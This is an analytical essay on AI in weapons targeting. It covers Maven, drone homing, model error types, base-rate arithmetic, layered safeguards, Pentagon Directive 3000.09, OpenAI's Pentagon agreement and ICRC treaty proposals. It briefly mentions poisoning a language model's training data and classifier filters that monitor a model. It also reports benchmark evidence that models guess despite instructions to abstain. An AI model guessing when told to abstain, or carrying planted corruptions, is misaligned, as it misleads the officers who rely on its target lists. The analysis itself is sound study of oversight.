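# Whether safeguards in AI-enabled weapons protect people when the underlying models are unreliable

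## How AI is used in weapons and how it goes wrong

AI-enabled weapon systems are weapons and targeting systems in which a trained model finds, identifies or recommends targets. A trained model is a program that learns its behaviour from many examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, as older software does. These systems include headquarters software that proposes buildings to bomb and small drones that steer themselves into vehicles. Armed forces already use them on a large scale. A Pentagon official told a conference that the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

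AI models used in weapons make mistakes, such as identifying a bus as a troop carrier or stating as fact something that no source contains. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that should not have been attacked. Militaries do not expect to eliminate model errors, so they rely on safeguards, which are measures that make a wrongful engagement less likely or less harmful when the model is wrong. Examples include an officer who must approve each strike, a second program that can block the first, and a mechanism that disarms the weapon when something breaks. People who study these weapons disagree about whether safeguards protect anyone when the underlying model is unreliable. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where in an attack the model is used and what kinds of errors it makes.

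### The steps of an attack

An attack has five steps. A person or program has to find a possible target, identify it, approve the attack, carry out the strike and assess the result.

Maven is decision-support software. It recommends targets or actions to people, who decide. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 because its drones and satellites collected far more than its analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, one analyst would need 85 years to go through a day of imagery from one commercial satellite company. Maven therefore goes through the material first. It takes in drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used it with 179 data sources. Maven's computer-vision models put a yellow box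 on the screen around anything that resembles a target.

Identification comes next, and people and models share the work. Analysts review the labels that the vision models attach. Since late 2024 the platform has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can now ask for targets such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and get a list ranked by strategic importance. In the approval step, a user picks a target, compares the aircraft or units that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. The strike itself can use an ordinary bomb or missile with no trained model in it. Afterwards the user watches the effects through the sensor feeds, while the software processes damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes. An error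 at this last step can carry over into the next round of strikes. If the software misreads a report and lists a destroyed site as still working, the site goes back on the target list, and a second strike could hit people who have since come to dig there.

The platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. CSIS maintains that this speed need not come at the expense of "analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about output and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS gives no figure for how many of the targets were correct.

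Some drones can home in on a target by themselves, which Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, call "last mile" autonomy. Ukrainian firms have developed it because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Typically, a pilot flying by video chooses a vehicle, the link drops during the approach, and software keeps the drone on course until it hits. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, sells a module that does this even when the target is moving. Although the pilot has chosen the target, the model steering the drone has to identify the same vehicle again in every new video frame, with nobody watching. Wood and colleagues describe the module as a fail-safe because the mission continues without the link. For bystanders, however, it removes a possible safeguard, since losing the link might otherwise have ended the attack.

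Some guided weapons can lock on to a target themselves. In an emergency, South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without its operator, using a model that its maker trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make four to nine hours of video, and they doubt that it is enough. The frame count seems weak evidence either way. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the usefulness of the training data depends on how many kinds of vehicle, terrain and weather it covers.

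An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate modern AI. Israel's Harpy, from the late 1980s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. It behaves predictably because its tracking is so simple. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to distinguish such weapons from newer ones that contain trained models. It lists Russia's Lancet, an exploding drone widely used in Ukraine, as reportedly one of the newer kind. More ambitious designs are in development. Boeing's Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kizilelma are uncrewed aircraft that would fly as subordinates of a piloted one. Software from the German firm Helsing has flown a Saab fighter in mock combat against a human pilot, with a person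 on board to supervise. In all of these, a commander approves an area and a kind of target once, at activation, and the model then selects and attacks the individual targets.

| Step | Decision-support system (Maven) | Drone with last-mile homing | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Model marks candidates in the sensor feeds | Pilot searches by video | Model searches the area |
| Identify | Model labels and ranks; analysts review | Pilot chooses; model then re-identifies frame by frame | Model matches objects to a kind of target |
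| Approve | A person consents to each strike | A person consents before the link drops | A person consents once, on activation |
| Strike | Ordinary bomb or missile | Model steers | Model steers and chooses the moment |
| Assess | People watch; model reads damage reports | People look afterwards, if they can | People or a model look afterwards |

Some weapons can change category during one mission. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target) may switch between asking a human and acting alone. A system's label is therefore a poor guide to whether a human or the weapon is identifying the target at a given moment.

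### Two kinds of model, two kinds of error

Most models in these systems are either image recognisers, which label pictures or other sensor data, or language models, which take in and produce text. The two types fail differently, so a safeguard that works for one may do little for the other.

An image recogniser learns from pictures that people have labelled. It picks up any patterns that separate tanks from tractors in those pictures, and nothing in the training forces it to use the features a human would. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood among trees, the model may be more likely to identify an object as a tank when there are trees around it. The model gives each new object a score and flags the object if the score is above a threshold that somebody chose. A lower threshold finds more targets but raises more false alarms.

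The most common problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it encounters in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They also describe a subtler case, in which developers may train a model on many landscapes but then tune and test it only in temperate Europe. The tuning can reduce its performance in the other landscapes, where it hasn't been tested. Accuracy in the field can therefore fall well below accuracy in testing, and the drop is hard to notice because a high confidence score looks the same whether or not the object resembles the training data.

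An enemy can cause the same mismatch on purpose. Netting, paint and decoys are old methods, but against a trained model they need only fool the model, which may be different from fooling a person. Dust, darkness or a damaged camera can also degrade the sensor data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry, among other scenarios, about a system that picks a target from faulty sensor readings faster than its operator can override it. One proposed remedy is to generate artificial training images of rare and difficult conditions. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, sees promise in this but warns that inaccurate artificial images could themselves distort what the weapon perceives, and computer-vision researchers still disagree about whether the method helps.

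Language models can also produce text that is plausible given their training and the documents they are given, but false. Boulanin lists several ways this could matter in a weapon. A model might describe a scene wrongly when someone asks it to estimate the harm to civilians nearby. It might turn a commander's spoken order into a plan the commander did not intend. An enemy might also tamper with the model by planting corrupted examples in its training data, which is easier when much of that data comes from the open internet. The errors are hard to catch because false statements read as fluently as true ones.

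There are figures on how often this happens, though not for warfare. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a set of difficult factual questions and records what each model does when it fails to get the answer right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer).

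Artificial Analysis measures roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November the rate was 59% for OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

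The 59% is a share of the questions the model failed to get right, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and it gave a wrong answer to only about five questions in every hundred. The difference is larger for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on the test. It has 79% right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which means about 12% wrong and a guessing rate of some 57%. Gemini 4 Argon got only 48% right, but just 2% wrong. Fable answers far more questions, but Argon's answers are more often true. Leaving partial answers aside, about 4 in 100 of Argon's answers are false, against 13 in 100 of Fable's. Which model would be better to use for a target list depends on what the people around it do when it returns no answer, and the benchmark does not measure that.

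The test also has no questions on targeting. Jackson and colleagues drew its questions from 42 civilian topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The answers are short and exact, such as a date or a number, and the model must give them from memory, without documents or search. A language model inside Maven works largely on material that the platform supplies, which should reduce some inventions but allows other errors, such as misreading a report. The 59% figure therefore can't be converted into a rate of bad target nominations. It is still evidence that models guess when they are unsure. The test tells each model to answer only if it is confident and says that no answer is better than a wrong one, yet several of the best models in the world still guess in half the cases or more. An instruction to admit uncertainty could fail in the same way in a military system.

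The habit also changes quickly from one model to the next, and a more capable model may show it more or less often. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% to 51% between one flagship model and the next. Two months later the rate rose to 59% in the successor, which scored higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index. This matters for a platform like Maven, whose builder, Palantir, advertises that customers can swap one language model for another. The screen would look the same after a swap, even if the rate had changed.

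### When targets are rare

A model can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose a drone surveys an area with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military and the rest civilian. The model flags 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. That is 95 military objects and 198 civilian ones, so only about a third of its 293 flags are correct.

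The overall accuracy of this model is close to 98%, since it gives the right verdict on 9,797 objects out of 10,000. (A model that never flagged anything would score 99%.) The trouble comes from the mix of objects. Write *p* for the share of objects that are military, *s* for the share of those that the model finds and *f* for the share of the rest that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

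*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p*, the share of objects that are military, is 1%, 32% of the model's flags are correct. Over a tank column, where half the objects are military, 98% of the same model's flags are correct. So a claim that a model's flags are "98% correct" means very little unless one knows where that figure was measured. The share of correct flags can also fall during a campaign with no change to the software, because as an air force destroys the obvious targets, the remaining ones make up a smaller part of what the sensors see.

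The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would improve the accuracy of the flags far more than finding more military objects would. A model that found all 100 military objects would still be right in only 34% of its flags. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the figure to 83%. An army that sets a low threshold to avoid missing any military objects gets more false alarms, so a smaller share of its flags are correct.

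The same arithmetic applies to people as to vehicles. Israel's Lavender system gives individuals a risk score based on phone records, social-media links and changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack, according to Wood and colleagues, who draw on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Lavender also searches a large population for a small group, although it is neither an image recogniser nor a language model. Even with a low rate of false alarms, it will flag many people who resemble the group but don't belong to it.

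A mistaken flag does not always lead to a wrongful attack. Some of the 198 will be rocks, and any safeguards the system has may prevent an attack on the rest.

### Reliability, safety and limits on use

A weapon is reliable if it does its task and safe if it doesn't cause wrongful harm. A weapon that hits the wrong vehicle fails at both, but a weapon can also be unreliable and still fairly safe, like a drone that turns back whenever its picture is unclear. The five military objects that the model missed in the example also show unreliability. Those misses could endanger the army's own soldiers, but they don't kill civilians.

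A more worrying possibility is that a system does exactly what its designers intended and still contributes to wrongful deaths, for instance by returning a target from an out-of-date database. US Central Command's preliminary explanation for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was an old map. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the AI systems in that war had largely performed as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that commanders use the systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If so, a more reliable model would produce still more targets for the same number of officers to check. Boulanin counts it as an accidental risk of military AI when the technology works but causes harm by allowing faster fighting.

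*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined the early American use of Maven for AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the system arrived, though this doesn't establish that the software caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. The increase is still a reason not to assume that better detection makes civilians safer.

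People debating military AI safety often confuse safeguards against error with use restrictions, which are rules or filters that forbid certain uses of a model. The best-known dispute over military AI in 2026 was about use restrictions. Anthropic's terms of service limited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with a clause permitting "any lawful use". According to CSIS, when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and required Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department.

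The terms in that dispute did not make Claude any less likely to be wrong. They allowed it to rank targets in a decision-support system, and they would not have protected anyone if it had listed a clinic among the missile batteries. A restriction can still save lives by keeping an unreliable model out of weapons where nobody could catch its mistakes. It gives the model fewer chances to make errors, and is judged by whether armed forces obey it. A safeguard has to protect people from the model's errors in the uses that are still allowed.

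So a safeguard should be judged by how it performs when the model is wrong. Its overall accuracy can be badly misleading. In the example of 10,000 objects, a second program that could block the model but always agreed with it would be right about 9,797 of them. It would also score 98%, yet it would stop none of the 198 false flags. An officer who approved every flag would get the same results. An officer who rejected nine in ten false flags and kept all the real ones would leave 95 real targets and about 20 false flags.

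## The case that layers of safeguards can make an unreliable model safe to use

People who hold this view accept that the models make mistakes. They argue for judging the whole system an armed force uses, which includes the model and the sensors, rules, tests and officers around it. They say bystanders are safe if that system rarely attacks the wrong target, however often the model makes mistakes.

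Engineers routinely build dependable machines from undependable parts. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out one way to do it in the 1950s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes that kept failing. Suppose that three components each give a wrong answer once in 100 tries, and the machine follows the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least two components are wrong on the same try. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

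3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about three in 10,000, which is more than 30 times better than any one component. (The method has a limit: if the components are wrong more than half the time, voting makes the result worse.)

At least where holding fire is safe, a weapon can use a simpler rule than a vote, under which an attack goes ahead only if every layer allows it. The drone described earlier surveys 10,000 objects and flags 95 military ones and 198 civilian ones, so only a third of its flags are correct. Suppose an officer rejects nine in ten of the false alarms, a separate program then blocks nine in ten of those that remain, and each wrongly rejects 5% of the real targets it checks. That would leave about 86 real targets and two false ones, so nearly 98% of the remaining flags would be correct. To reach that share by improving the model alone, its makers would have to cut its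 false alarms about ninetyfold.

The nine-in-ten rates are invented, and the program has to catch nine in ten of the errors that the officer missed. But the arithmetic explains why someone can know that a model is wrong two times in three and still think it reasonable to use.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies this thinking to American weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It places obligations on the people who design, test, approve and use the weapon, but sets no limit on how often a model may err.

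Designers must build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again when the software changes. They must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests, a duty directly relevant to distribution shift.

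A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from its operator. A drone with orders to search one valley for 30 minutes would have to stop when the time ran out. This limits how far an error can spread but does little to prevent a misidentification inside the valley. If the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier in the tenth minute, the attack is still within the limits of time and place. A commander could add a minimum confidence score, but a model can give a wrong identification a high score.

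Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, its targets or the environment it is meant to operate in triggers a new review.

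The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a human to approve each attack. A commander can exercise "appropriate" judgment by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claimed in June 2026 that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same misunderstanding about the 2012 version.

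The directive also leaves "appropriate" undefined, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised as ambiguous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. Their argument has some merit, since a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship has seconds to act and few civilians nearby, while a drone over a town may have minutes to act and many civilians below. But the vagueness also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a weapon fails to meet the standard.

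The directive also gives no number for an acceptable error rate. Under it, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It defines an unintended engagement narrowly, as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If a model lists a school as a barracks, and an officer believes it and orders a strike, the strike might not count as unintended on a literal reading, because the officer intended to hit that building.

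Some weapons skip the senior review but must still be tested. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, so it would include a drone with last-mile homing. Another covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. Sometimes a weapon is exempt only because of a rule about how it is operated. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission themselves, though an operator makes the final decision to attack.

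Software that isn't part of a weapon falls outside the directive. That probably includes much of what Maven does. The directive's definitions mention functions such as cueing and ranking targets, but only as parts of a weapon system.

Outsiders can't tell how well the senior review works or whether it has rejected any bad designs. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, Breaking Defense reported. After the 2023 rewrite, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had gone through it (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

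It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026. The government kept treating it as in force after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a January memo on speeding up military AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in concluding that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and there is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon met it. A new version could change any of these provisions.

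### Programs that can only block an attack

Some supporters of layered safeguards want the weapon itself to include a program that can withhold fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed the best-known example with US Army funding and described it in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast.

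The governor sits between the software that proposes a lethal action and the hardware that carries it out. It first collects evidence about the target and its surroundings from the sensors and the mission data. It then compares the evidence with two sets of written rules. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking a hospital. Obligations come from the mission's orders, such as an instruction to attack enemy vehicles in a certain zone. The weapon may fire only if

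at least one obligation applies **and** no prohibition applies.

The governor therefore blocks fire by default, even in situations the rule-writers never imagined. If the rules permit a proposed attack, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and tries other weapons and aiming points to reduce it. It blocks the attack if every option would cause too much harm relative to the target's military value. In a simulation by Arkin and his colleagues, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor did not let it fire because the rules protected the site.

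An engineer can read these rules and a lawyer can check them, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a trained model. But the governor applies its rules to a description of the scene that may come from a trained model. If the model has labelled a bus as a troop carrier, the governor will apply the rules for troop carriers. It worked in the cemetery because it also had the location, which didn't depend on recognising the fighters. So the governor can stop a weapon from attacking something correctly identified as protected, but it can't correct a false identification.

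The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have a more modest proposal, which they call "minimally-just AI". It would only recognise some things that are plainly off limits, such as a red cross on a roof or a person surrendering, and call off the attack or divert the weapon. It would not try to decide which attacks are right, and a person or another program would still choose the targets.

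This design is appealing because its errors don't add to the wrongful attacks that would happen without it. If the program misses a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have anyway, and if it detects one that isn't there, the attacker loses a legitimate target. Even a program that detects only half the red crosses could therefore save people.

This reasoning holds only if stopping the attack does not itself get someone killed, and if the people in charge do not become less careful because the program is there. The first condition is more doubtful for a weapon that defends a base than for one that bombs a building. As for the second, if officers approve twice as many doubtful strikes because they expect the program to catch the wrongful ones, a program that catches half of those leaves as many wrongful strikes as before.

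A blocking program could have caught the error that led an American gunship to destroy a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. About a minute before opening fire, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. The hospital was on headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. A computer can easily compare two sets of coordinates without using a trained model.

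But many victims of wrongful engagements, such as a family in a car, display no emblem and appear on no list. The school in Minab might have been on a list, but that wouldn't have helped if the list was as old as the map that Central Command provisionally blamed. An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, which is already a war crime. This would protect the truck from attack without directly endangering civilians, but commanders who saw it happen often would be tempted to switch the program off.

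### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

AI companies now make a similar argument. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company relies on four layers of safeguards to enforce these limits, and says the layers together protect better than a usage policy alone.

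The models run only in cloud data centres, and OpenAI does not install them on weapons or other devices. This restricts how the models can be used but does not affect whether their answers are true.

OpenAI also runs its own filters, including classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor the main one and can block it. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reports that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that such controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. That may be true for enforcing restrictions. But according to the announcement, the classifiers' job is to verify that nobody crosses the red lines. A request to rank targets crosses none of them, so a classifier built for that job would let the ranking through even if it contained errors. OpenAI could guard against such errors with a filter that compared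 every proposed target with the source documents, but the announcement doesn't describe one.

OpenAI staff with security clearances will help the government use the models, and its safety researchers will be "in the loop". These people could well catch errors. For example, an engineer who noticed that a model kept inventing coordinates could get it fixed. But the announcement gives them no role in approving individual targets, and a small team could hardly check each one at the pace of the Iran war, so they would mostly help after the first mistakes.

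The contract is the last layer. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is weaker than the red line in the same announcement, which rules out any directing of autonomous weapons. The main policy on the subject, the 2023 Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a human to approve each attack, so it is unclear how many cases the clause covers. The contract also cites the directive in requiring rigorous testing before any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This is the only published term aimed at errors, and the Pentagon was already required to do that testing.

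OpenAI says the contract locks in the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they stood when it signed. In the published excerpt, the sentence on testing cites the directive by date, but the clause on human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date. The full contract isn't public and may settle elsewhere whether later policy changes apply.

OpenAI may also have less control over the filters than it suggested in February, when it said it had "full discretion" over them. The June White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter that blocks a soldier's request could count as preventing use. The government might approve the filters, but they would then stay in place only as long as it continued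 to approve them.

OpenAI's boldest claim is that cloud deployment makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on the device. This is right for some weapons. A drone whose radio link is jammed can't use a model in a data centre, and a distant model couldn't react fast enough to steer a drone into a moving vehicle.

But a weapon is autonomous if no person intervenes between activation and attack, wherever its computer is. Suppose a drone sends pictures over a satellite link to a data centre, where a model picks a building and returns its coordinates. A simple autopilot then flies the drone into the building. Nobody has approved the target, even though no trained model was on board. A one-minute delay wouldn't matter, since buildings don't move. Glover relays a related objection from an unnamed source, who told The Verge that much of the work of finding, identifying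 and tracking targets happens in the cloud anyway. Cloud deployment therefore keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons that must work without a link, but the filters and the contract have to keep them out of the rest. Cloud deployment also doesn't stop the models from recommending targets to people in a decision-support system.

### Human error and the cost of delay

Supporters of military AI often add that critics should compare it with soldiers rather than with perfection. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some take revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it could wait until the target was clearer. On this argument, a weapon that sometimes attacks the wrong people is still an improvement if soldiers would do so more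 often without it.

If a system would reduce deaths, each month that review delays it means more people die. Hegseth made the national-security version of this argument in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He predicted a lasting race in military AI in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend it to do.

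Hegseth has since turned the idea into policy for defence against drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo under which officials must treat delay in reviewing counter-drone requests as an operational risk. The memo also aims to cut the time it takes to approve tested systems for military networks from months to days or weeks. The argument is strongest here because the targets are machines and soldiers may die while waiting for approval. But the memo covers bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where a system that mistook a small aircraft for a drone could kill people.

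Hegseth's comparison is harder to accept for attacks on targets in cities, partly because the two risks fall on different people. Moving slowly endangers American security, while many of the people a misaligned targeting model would kill are foreign civilians. Someone could still think the trade is worthwhile, but they would have to say how much weight they give those civilians' lives.

The comparison with soldiers has to cover the number of attacks as well as the error rate. Suppose soldiers alone would carry out 100 attacks, ten of them wrongful, and a new system halves the error rate but makes 300 attacks possible. Wrongful attacks would then rise to 15. The extra attacks might shorten the war and save more people than they kill, but that would need separate evidence. The strike rate in Iran suggests that a large increase in attacks is realistic.

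Human error is also a reason to add safeguards to human decisions, which does not require handing any decision to a model. An automatic check against the no-strike list could have stopped the gunship crew in Kunduz without any AI choosing targets. A model with safeguards should therefore be compared with a soldier who has the same safeguards, and the model has to do better than that soldier.

### What the argument needs

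The result in the drone survey example depends heavily on how many errors each layer catches. If the officer and the program each caught half of the false flags that reached them, instead of nine in ten, about 50 would get through instead of two, and the share of correct flags would fall from 98% to 63%. An army would need to know how many errors each layer catches to tell whether its safeguards were working.

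A layer can plausibly catch a high share of errors when it has information that the model lacked. The no-strike list at Kunduz, for example, contained information that the crew didn't have. An officer who looks at a fresh video of the building may notice children in the yard, but one who sees only the label "barracks" and a confidence score has little reason to object. The layers must also miss different errors, or adding more of them will help far less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Each layer also needs enough time to act before the weapon hits.

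Someone has to measure how well the safeguards work when the model is wrong, and keep measuring after the weapon enters service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects for an October 2026 report. According to NPR, officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may improve.

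Congress is considering rules that would help. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require a means of stopping each weapon, along with records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, much as aviation authorities do. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they record a safeguard catching an error, which helps establish how often it does. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, whose budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

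## The case that human judgment and limits on use are the real protection

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), many governments and a coalition of campaign groups doubt that filters and tests can make a model trustworthy enough to pick targets when civilians are nearby. They want people who understand the situation to decide on attacks. They would allow a weapon that picks its own targets only in places and against targets where its mistakes are unlikely to kill civilians.

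Limits of this kind can work even if the model doesn't improve. The drone in the earlier example wrongly flags 2% of civilian objects, so it produced 198 false flags in an area with 9,900 of them. Over a stretch of front that also has 100 military objects but only 100 civilian ones, it would produce about two. A cap on attacks also helps, because however bad its model is, a drone limited to three attacks per flight can't make more than three wrongful attacks per flight.

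The commander still has to know where the civilians are. Confining a weapon to a district thought to be empty does not protect families who moved back last week.

### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would limit

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that helps victims of war and promotes the laws of war, recommended a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its worry starts with how these weapons select targets. The user gives the weapon a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, and the weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to that profile. The user therefore doesn't choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

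The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. States would also limit how long and over what area each weapon operates, and how many attacks it makes. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

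Armed forces already do much of this. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that they mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, away from civilians and with an operator watching. The ICRC fears that armed forces are relaxing these limits as they use AI in targeting and buy more weapons that search for targets.

Read literally, the ban on unpredictable weapons could cover most of the newer designs, because the ICRC gives weapons that incorporate machine learning (the technique that produces trained models) as a likely example. The ICRC's reasoning is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because nobody can have tested the version that attacks. The case is harder for a model that stays fixed during the mission, because testers can measure how often it errs in conditions they have tried, even though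 they can't explain each identification. A treaty would have to settle whether such a model counts as predictable.

The proposal also doesn't cover decision-support systems such as Maven, or weapons that only home in on a target a person has chosen. For those, protection has to come from the people who approve the strikes and from the existing laws of war.

Land mines offer some evidence on whether limits work. They are crude autonomous weapons, since a person or vehicle sets them off without any further decision by the soldier who laid them. States first tried to regulate them, and by 1996 the rules included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most states decided that these rules were not enough for mines that people set off, and banned those in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. This history supports the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons aimed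 at people better than it supports the proposed limits on other autonomous weapons, because the rules that most states found inadequate were also limits on use.

### The legal argument

The ICRC derives its limits from three rules in the laws of war. Under the first, distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. They also may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

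A tank is nearly always a military objective, but a hotel or a pickup truck becomes one only while the enemy is using it in a way that contributes to the fighting and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers, and that could just as easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A better image recogniser might not help, because the trucks are the same kind and differ only in who is using them and why.

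Judgments about people are even harder. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it.

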